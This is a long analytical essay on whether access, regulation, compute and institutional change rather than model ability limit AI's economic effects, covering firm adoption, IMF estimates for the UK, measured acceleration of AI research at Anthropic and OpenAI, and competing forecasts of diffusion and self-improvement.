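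A sensible firm might restrict an agent because its mistakes are expensive. Suppose the agent saves $20 on each refund it handles but makes a serious mistake in 3 percent of cases, and each mistake costs $1,000. Mistakes then cost an average of $30 per refund, so the firm loses $10 per refund if the agent works alone. If an employee checks each refund for $12 and catches every mistake, the firm gains $8, less than half of the possible saving. The agent's unreliability causes this shortfall, although the firm's rule requiring checks is the more visible obstacle.

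If a better model makes serious mistakes in only 0.5 percent of cases, those mistakes cost an average of $5 per refund. The firm should then stop checking, because it would gain $15 per refund instead of $8. The break-even point is an error rate of 1.2 percent, and a firm that keeps checking when its rate is well below that really is slow. An outsider who sees only the checking rule can't tell whether it is sensible or out of date, and neither can a firm that doesn't measure its agent's errors.

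Firms can easily measure an agent's error rate on common tasks, but not on rare ones. If employees check 250 refunds that an agent handled and find no serious mistakes, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1.2 percent. A busy shop could check that many in a day, but a firm that uses an agent for ten mergers a year would need 25 years, which is longer than any model stays in use.

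The law also helps determine how much a mistake costs the firm. Banks worry that they will have to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that think they might be liable are stopping. If a clearer rule cut the firm's cost per mistake from $1,000 to $300, the firm would gain $11 per refund by letting the agent work alone, even with errors in 3 percent of cases. The rule would have the same effect on use as a better model. But if it only moved the other $700 to the customer, the firm's gain would overstate the gain to society.

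In some work, what an AI agent can do is hard to separate from what it is allowed to do. At the safety-regulated company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, experimental agents could analyse possible malfunctions, rate their severity and draw up a table of requirements. But the company had to document the limits of a tool's behaviour before relying on it, and the agents were too unpredictable for that. A more intelligent model might still not meet this requirement unless it was also more predictable.

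### Evidence that could separate access from ability

Two comparisons would separate the effect of access from the effect of model ability in firms. One is between similar teams that use the same model with different access. The other follows a firm whose access stays the same as it replaces one model with the next. Both should measure finished work per hour, with the time people spend checking included in the hours.

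Epoch AI's tests are close to a study of successive models in one organisation. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to give his own tasks to AI, and it failed them all. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch had begun to automate that step in its daily work. Here, ability had been the main limit, and Epoch acted soon after a model became good enough.

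The average scores are less clear. Between the October and November rounds, Anthropic's best result rose by about 17 points while OpenAI's stayed the same. This comparison holds only if the tasks and grading didn't change. Epoch studies AI, so it probably adopts useful models faster than a hospital or an insurer would. AI companies have the same advantage because they use each new model in their own work.

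Models still fail at some tasks that sound trivial. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho forecast a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's websites by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by the middle of 2028. The AI tool Ho tried could copy part of the article but had trouble with the footnotes. A firm whose work includes many such tasks might gain little from a model that can prove theorems.

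Evidence on access across firms is weaker. The 12 companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied differed in access, but they also differed in their work and their models. In a statistical comparison of countries, Bellon and colleagues found that AI-related skills explained more of the difference in firms' adoption rates than infrastructure or openness to trade did. The best models are on sale in many of these countries, so the models' ability is unlikely to explain much of the difference. But the analysis covers how many firms use AI, not how much they gain from it. Skilled staff may also matter partly because they make up for the models' weaknesses, in which case firms with better models would need them less.

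A study in real firms could usefully follow Han's laboratory experiments, which changed the model and the rules for sharing information separately. A company could give half its teams full access to its records and the other half limited access, then give half of each group a better model. If the better model helped mainly the teams with full access, access and ability would be complements.

### The IMF's estimates for the United Kingdom

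Bellon and colleagues also estimated how much a whole economy could gain from removing some of these obstacles. In their model of the UK, firms give a task to AI when it costs less than paying people to do it. Without new AI policies, AI raises output by about 8 percent over ten years. Greater efficiency (total factor productivity) accounts for only 1.4 percentage points of that gain, and the rest comes mainly from investment in computing and other equipment. The efficiency gain averages about 0.14 percent a year, which would be very hard to see in annual productivity figures.

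| Effect on UK output | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no new policies | 3.26% | 7.96% |
| Extra from clearer regulation | 1.24 points | 1.72 points |
| Extra from more AI skills | 0.83 points | 1.58 points |

Clearer regulation helps in the model because firms avoid tasks when they are unsure what the law allows. The reform removes half of the regulatory constraint. The other half is requirements that Bellon and colleagues think should stay even as AI improves, such as having a qualified professional take responsibility for a medical decision. The skills policy halves the extra pay AI specialists receive, which would require 27 percent more specialists after five years and 43 percent more after ten.

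Bellon and colleagues conclude that the two policies together could increase the output gains from AI by two-thirds. That fits the five-year figures, where the separate effects add up to 63 percent of the original gain, but after ten years the total is only 41 percent. Their estimate of the effect of regulation rests on a rough assumption. In a PwC survey, about 20 percent of executives reported significant regulatory limits, and they take this to mean that regulatory uncertainty holds back 20 percent of potential adoption. A firm whose executive reports a significant limit may have lost much more or much less than 20 percent.

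The largest effect in the paper comes from the price of foreign AI. Bellon and colleagues use "restricted access" to mean a markup on what UK firms pay to adopt foreign models, which might result from a trade dispute or weak competition among suppliers. A 25 percent markup cuts the five-year output gain from 3.26 to 0.54 percent, a loss of about £82 billion a year. If UK firms could switch to a domestic model that was 90 percent as good, they would recover about half of that loss.

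A 25 percent markup reduces the gains so much because the model's assumed saving from AI averages only 27 percent of a task's cost. Work that costs £100 when people do it costs £73 with AI. The markup raises that to about £91, which removes two-thirds of the saving. At a 40 percent markup, AI costs about £102, so the saving disappears, as does the whole five-year productivity gain in the IMF's results.

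The 27 percent figure comes from experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier. If later models cut the cost of a task by 60 percent, work that cost £100 would cost £40, or £56 after a 40 percent markup, and firms would still have good reason to use them. Falling prices would also reduce the effect of a markup. If the whole cost of adopting AI fell by 90 percent a year, as the cost of using the models has, a 25 percent markup would delay firms by only about five weeks. But Bellon and colleagues assume that users receive only part of the fall in price, and firms also have to pay specialists to implement AI, whose wages rise in the model as more firms compete for them.

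## Do the same limits apply inside AI companies?

AI companies can give their agents most of the access that agents at an insurer or a hospital lack. A company that develops a model can use it before any customer does. It owns its code and the records of its earlier experiments, chooses its own research problems, and can usually try an idea without outside consent. Companies do place some restrictions on internal use for safety.

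These companies also matter most for the pace of AI progress. If agents speed up AI research, better agents arrive sooner and may speed it up again, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. An obstacle to AI research has wider effects than an obstacle to drug trials, because it holds back everything that later models might do.

### What the companies report

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. Tom's Hardware reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. According to the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, Claude's share had passed 90 percent by September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

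These figures measure how much code is written, regardless of who had the idea for it. An engineer may have designed a program that Claude wrote, and much of the extra code may be for jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the eightfold increase as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

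Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. It used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on what those models counted as leading it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) instead counts how many tasks agents completed. In October, researchers gave agents tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of them without help, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

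OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives similar figures for September, based on an AI classifier's judgment of whether each task had succeeded. The figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they overstate agents' success if agents fail more often at those tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would raise the success rate, or started to delegate harder ones, which would hide some of the improvement. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

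Because these agents work on the company's own code and with its own tools, poor access is a less likely explanation for their failures than it would be at an insurer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares results inside companies with forecasts based on benchmarks. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human about 12 minutes. The benchmarks imply that they should succeed at that rate on tasks 33 times as long. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks' preference for tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

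### Why more code doesn't mean equally fast progress

Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of the week writing code, and agents cut that time to zero. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the researcher finishes projects only 1.7 times as fast, however much code the agents can write.

OpenAI expects bottlenecks like those in Jones's model to slow its own research. To improve a model, researchers must design a change, build the software to test it, catch bugs, judge the results and include the best ideas in a large training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort over time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

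Agents have already relieved one bottleneck at OpenAI, the time researchers spend getting help with the company's own software. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

Agents are also getting better at deciding what to do next, which could become a more important bottleneck as coding takes less effort. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The test covered only the next step, though. Choosing a research direction for the next year is harder to test because it takes months to find out whether the choice was good.

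### Has AI progress sped up?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best available evidence on whether automation has sped up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

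The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, but the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

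METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

Anthropic's own assessment was lower at first. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that AI might soon have doubled the pace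 of progress.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that the acceleration may instead come from training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI began this training in 2024, and its models started to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If coding agents were the cause, we might expect OpenAI, which also uses them heavily, to have sped up a second time. Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

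The timing partly supports this explanation. The faster trend began around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026. Agents could have sped up researchers without leading any projects. METR thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025, and its 80 percent estimate is about what has kept progress fast since then. The public can't judge that estimate because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

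### The shortage of computing power

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it. AI companies therefore need chips for experiments, much as drug companies need laboratories for assays. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

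In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress if computing power kept growing at its old rate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use it better. If each has supplied half of past progress and growth in training compute stays the same, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the pace of progress to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

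Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

progress in methods = √(labour × experiments).

If experiments don't speed up, labour has to become nine times as productive for methods to arrive three times as fast. Cotra's range is four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration. The range rises to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

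Cotra's formula corresponds to a substitution parameter (θ) of zero, so the gains from extra labour have no ceiling. With Jones's preferred value of −1, the shortage of experiments matters much more. The table uses the same half-and-half split and holds experiments at their old pace.

| Increase in research labour | Overall progress, Cotra's assumption (θ = 0) | Overall progress, Jones's value (θ = −1) |
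|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 900 times | 15.5 times | 1.5 times |

With θ at −1, Jones's value, overall progress can never be more than 1.5 times as fast. If automation has doubled the pace at Anthropic, computing power is a weaker bottleneck than that value implies. But if the true acceleration is 1.4 times, METR's lower figure, it would be consistent with Jones's value and a ninefold increase in labour, so the public evidence can't rule out a low ceiling.

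Evidence on how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become is also weak. Cotra reports that staff informally estimate a speed-up of about 12 times. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at that time.

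The share of work that Claude leads is not enough on its own to explain a tenfold speed-up. If agents did 26 percent of the research work for free and everyone moved to the rest, Jones's formula would make research labour about 1.8 times as productive. A tenfold increase would also require agents to speed up most of the work that people still lead. That is possible, since researchers use agents throughout the day, but neither the 26 percent figure nor the amount of code shows that it has happened.

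### Two estimates that give opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should use much more computing per researcher when computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, that ratio should hardly change.

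One specification counts all the computing power available for research. Computing power became much cheaper over the decade, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, so labour and computing appear to be good substitutes.

The other specification counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. Suppose a company's research computing grows a hundredfold, but its largest model also comes to need a hundred times as much computing to train. The company can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each has become more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with researchers, so the two appear to be strong complements.

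The disagreement is therefore about which experiments are useful. If tests on small models show how a method will work in large ones, total computing power is the better measure, and skilled researchers can learn a lot from many small tests. If only large tests are informative, companies need more computing power to keep learning at the same rate. The data cover only four companies, and in none of them did research labour increase tenfold while computing power followed its previous trend, so neither estimate is strong evidence about what happens when agents do most of the research.

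### Can better experiments get round the shortage?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies who could think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, computing power would keep growing at its recent rate.

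Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not speed up research enormously. Another pointed out that some techniques work only in large models. Training on human feedback improves GPT-3 and GPT-4, for instance, but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it.

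The researchers also suggested ways to learn more from the same chips. Agents could read the whole research literature before choosing what to test, catch subtle bugs before an experiment starts, or stop a failing experiment early. They could also work on problems that need little computing power, such as writing better instructions for existing models or building software that lets models use tools.

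If a company can run 100 experiments a month and bugs ruin 20 of them, perfect code would raise the number of useful experiments only from 80 to 100, a gain of 25%. The limit on gains from better ideas is harder to estimate. One researcher suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value. If so, an agent that could recognise them in advance would help far more than one that only prevented bugs. Another researcher thought that people were already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results would stop agents from becoming much better at it.

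Agents can also ease the limit on how many experiments a company can run, because faster code lets the same chips run more of them. Anthropic repeatedly tests new models on speeding up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with an unreleased model in April 2026. But experts have probably already spent years improving a company's main training code, which leaves less room for improvement than in a test exercise.

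The agents use computing power too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but the chips that run those agents can't run experiments at the same time.

Companies also can't use all their chips for research, because customers' payments help to buy them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that ten of 25 researchers cited limited computing power as a reason for companies to keep their best research models for internal use, and ten cited the need for money as a reason to release them. AI companies may not need customers' consent to do research, but they need money from customers or from investors who expect revenue later.

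Researchers in the Forethought interviews estimated that 900 times as much labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. That range covers most of the gap between the table's results of 15.5 under Cotra's assumption and 1.5 under Jones's value. The interviews therefore support the view that computing power would hold progress far below the growth in labour, but they don't show how far below.

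In interviews held in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more because they work with unreleased models, but they may also have chosen their jobs because they expected rapid progress. The sample was not representative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the organisers recruited some of them because they had written about self-improving AI.

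### What it would mean if progress kept pace with automation

If AI progress speeds up nearly in step with automation, a shortage of chips must be easier to work around than many of the interviewed researchers expected. That speedup would also strengthen the case that poor access holds back AI elsewhere, because similar models would be having large effects in the companies that give them the best access. As in mathematics, though, part of the effect may come from models being easier to train for this work, because a computer can score many AI experiments.

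If agents do more and more of the research but progress stays at its present pace, the cause could be a shortage of chips, the agents' poor judgement about what to test, or that the remaining ideas are harder to find. A company could distinguish between these by giving some teams more chips and others a better model. If chips are the limit, the teams with more of them should improve their methods faster, while the others should have a growing queue of good experiments. If judgement is the limit, extra chips would mostly produce more uninformative results, and the better model would help more. If neither change helped much, the likelier explanation would be that ideas have become harder to find.

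The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so its published data can't be used to separate the two effects. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered computing power a serious limit.

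## What does this imply for forecasts of AI's effects?

A forecast about AI can concern when a capability will exist, how fast capabilities are improving, or when their effects will reach people. People often confuse these when they argue about the future. Someone who expects superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) by 2030 is forecasting a capability, but could still doubt that AI will cure most diseases by 2035. Similarly, if AI companies find ways around the shortage of chips, better models will arrive sooner, but patients and office workers may not notice much for years.

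Forecasters may be better at predicting AI's capabilities than its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says his predictions about society were wrong overall, even in direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. This is only one forecaster's record, and the people assessing it disagree with him about what comes next.

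A small survey found that people can nearly agree about AI progress and still disagree about its effects. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published the views of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The specialists' median estimate was a 20 percent chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists' median was 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' was 18 percent.

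The groups also estimated the chances of extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median estimates were all above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. The gap did not close when the groups supposed that AI progress had already tripled in speed. This may partly be because they still disagreed about how capable AI would be. The specialists generally took the tripling to imply AI as capable as people in every area, while the superforecasters were split on this.

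### A drug that takes twelve years

Suppose a new drug needs four years of discovery, then eight years of trials and regulatory review. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) A project that starts in January 2027 produces a drug in January 2039. Now suppose an AI agent can do the discovery in a month, provided it has the patient records and laboratory results it needs.

| What changes | Discovery | Trials and review | Drug arrives |
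|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | January 2039 |
| An agent does the discovery | 1 month | 8 years | February 2035 |
| The agent waits two years for records | 2 years 1 month | 8 years | February 2037 |
| Trials and review take half as long, without an agent | 4 years | 4 years | January 2035 |
| An agent does the discovery, and trials and review take half as long | 1 month | 4 years | February 2031 |

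The agent makes discovery 48 times as fast but the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast, and even a perfect successor could save only one more month.

If a hospital takes two years to release the records an AI agent needs to develop a drug, the drug arrives two years later. The delay doesn't change how capable the agent is or how fast AI companies improve its successors. A forecaster who learns of the delay should therefore predict a later date for the drug without changing forecasts of AI capability.

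The estimate also depends on the assumption that trials and review take eight years, which is as much about people and institutions as about biology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people often point to clinical trials as the bottleneck and stop there. They go on to ask what prevents drug developers from doing more of the testing by computer and how regulators could reorganise their work. Better discovery might also shorten the trials if it leads to drugs with larger benefits.

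### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, application and diffusion each have their own speed limit, and that progress at the early stages depends on lessons from the later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, compares AlphaZero, a chess program that surpassed every human player after a few hours of games against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have taken about 20 years to develop because each version had to pass painstaking trials on real roads.

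If most valuable work is more like driving than chess, the three forecasts are harder to separate. A company that can't put its agent into hospitals can't learn from the agent's mistakes there, so poor access delays future capabilities as well as present effects. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They add that some knowledge requires experiments on people or whole economies, and that societies will not and should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

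*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that neither breakthroughs nor disappointing releases give the essay's supporters much reason to change their minds, because the essay's argument is about what happens after a capability exists. The position is consistent, but it makes the forecast hard to test. The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome without giving probabilities, and nobody can check a prediction of "decades" for a long time.

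In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide had dismissed self-improvement as a route to superintelligence because of the obstacles outside AI systems. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improving AI. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

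### Why others expect years

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that these factors severely limit intelligence at first, but that AI increasingly finds ways around them, for instance by inventing better experiments.

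Such a forecast is compatible with the drug example because independent drugs can go through trials at the same time. If agents found a century's worth of good candidates in early 2027, and there were enough patients and clinics to test them all, the drugs would reach the market in 2035. That is within Amodei's range, even with no trial running faster than it does now. The forecast therefore doesn't require a tenfold speedup of each drug's twelve-year process, which would leave 1.2 years for everything, including trials and review.

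Discoveries that build on one another can't all be tested at the same time. If each generation of drugs depends on how patients responded to the last, three generations at eight years each take 24 years, even when discovery takes no time. Amodei's forecast therefore depends partly on how much of a century's medical progress consists of separate advances. It also depends on a huge increase in the capacity to run trials, when recruiting patients for them is already difficult.

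Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also reject their comparison of AI with older technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI resembles smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years rather than decades. Software can spread faster than electric motors did because it needs no new buildings and its maker can improve it for every customer overnight.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that adoption means use rather than availability. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, two years after the first mass-market products. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent of adults after three years, but a PC cost far more to try, and the AI use amounted to 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that surveys of adults leave out AI running inside companies' software, and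 so probably miss much of the heaviest use.

Search engines and smartphones also required little change from organisations. An office worker could start using a search engine without anyone's approval, but a hospital can't hand prescribing over to AI that way. AI will probably spread as quickly as search engines did where one person can decide to use it, and much more slowly where an institution has to change its rules.

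*Lab vs. Life* suggests two further replies open to advocates of fast change. The first is that AI might adapt to existing work, whereas earlier technologies required firms to rearrange work around them. An agent that can operate a firm's old software and read its badly organised files spares the firm some of the reorganisation that made electrification slow. The second is that start-ups and lightly regulated countries might adopt AI quickly and take business from everyone else, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that liability, regulation and customers' caution would still restrain adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The competition argument is convincing where customers can switch suppliers, as in software or design, but much weaker for air traffic control.

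Even rapid progress in AI can leave daily life almost unchanged for a while. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI models, describes spending several weeks in New England when it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. Part of the reason is that AI has given most people few tangible new goods. Lambert thinks the world is less than five years into a revolution that could take a century.

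### Patel, Erdil and the date of powerful AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil disagree mainly about capability. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

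Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Trying many ideas and connecting methods from neighbouring fields could therefore be enough for AI research.

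In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who said that daily work with AI looked nothing like this. Patel largely agreed, saying that models are worse than people at almost everything and that their inability to learn on the job holds them back. But Patel expects AI research to remove such weaknesses, because improvements in learning methods made for one task often help with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

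Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Those are reasonable tests of general learning, but they are less informative about whether an agent could run a clinical trial, and Patel's forecast depends on them being good enough for "every field".

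In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil questions whether the feedback loop would continue, since AI researchers might not be able to keep making large gains from a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion in AI ability that produces systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's forecast is partly about access, since AI companies may lack the chips and data that their own agents need.

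Some spending data fit Erdil's caution. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes a chart posted by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, in which each $1 billion of AI spending in 2024 was associated with a gain of 6.58 points on an index of AI ability. By the third quarter of 2026, the gain had fallen to 0.76 points. If progress depends on rapidly growing budgets, it could slow when they stop growing. But a point on the index may not be worth the same at every level, and companies also spend on serving customers, which does little to improve the next model.

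Patel's best argument against Erdil is that models improved enormously at mathematics without new observations of the world. The best reply on Erdil's side is that a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method may occupy thousands of chips. Neither argument is enough to determine how far the feedback loop would go.

Patel and Erdil also forecast different events. Patel's date of 2030 is for AI matching the best experts, and Erdil's date of 2040 is for AI automating the economy. Both forecasts could be correct if firms, laboratories and regulators moved slowly enough for automation to take another ten years.

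### Why effects may come abruptly

A capability that improves smoothly can still have sudden effects. *Gradually, then Suddenly* gives the example of digital cameras, which remained a niche product until their pictures were about as good as a typical Polaroid's, then took over the market within a couple of years. The firm that stops checking refunds once its agent's error rate falls below 1.2 percent has a similar threshold. If many firms face similar costs, they may all stop checking at about the same time.

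Work made up of several steps can produce jumps too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), firms can let AI carry out a run of consecutive steps, called a chain, and better AI raises productivity non-linearly. As an illustration, suppose a job has five one-hour steps and a person spends half an hour checking the result of each chain. If AI can do every step except the third, the person does that step and checks two chains, which takes two hours. Once AI can do the third step as well, the person has only one chain to check, which takes half an hour, so automating a one-hour step saves an hour and a half.

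Slow steps can also turn steady progress into a lull followed by a surge. If agents enabled companies to start trials of ten times as many good drugs from 2027, and there was room to test them all, approvals would stay flat until 2035 and then rise tenfold. Someone looking at approvals in 2033 would wrongly conclude that AI had done nothing for medicine.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument for abrupt effects. It models how people and AI agents form firms, and distinguishes two abilities. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and raises output per worker in firms of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. Large firms can divide work more finely, but they lose information in handoffs and spend more time in meetings.

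In their worked example, the size at which a firm produces most per worker is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1.

| Average coordination score | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula doesn't include competence, so making agents better at coding doesn't change the best firm size. A small improvement in coordination has little effect at 0.75 but a large one near 1. Above 1, each additional agent makes the others more productive on balance, and in a large enough market one giant AI firm takes over.

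Employment can fall gradually or suddenly. In one version of the example, people and AI agents work in the same firm. As the agents' competence rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm cuts its human specialists from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another version, people work in separate firms that compete with AI-only firms. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the agents' coordination reaches about 0.85, still well below 1. At that point the AI-only firms become cheaper, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

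"Gradually" here means gradually as ability rises, not as time passes. If one new model raised competence from 3 to 3.3, the change in the gradual version could also take only months. The change in the sudden version is sharp partly because the example's human firms are identical. Real firms have different costs, so some would close earlier than others.

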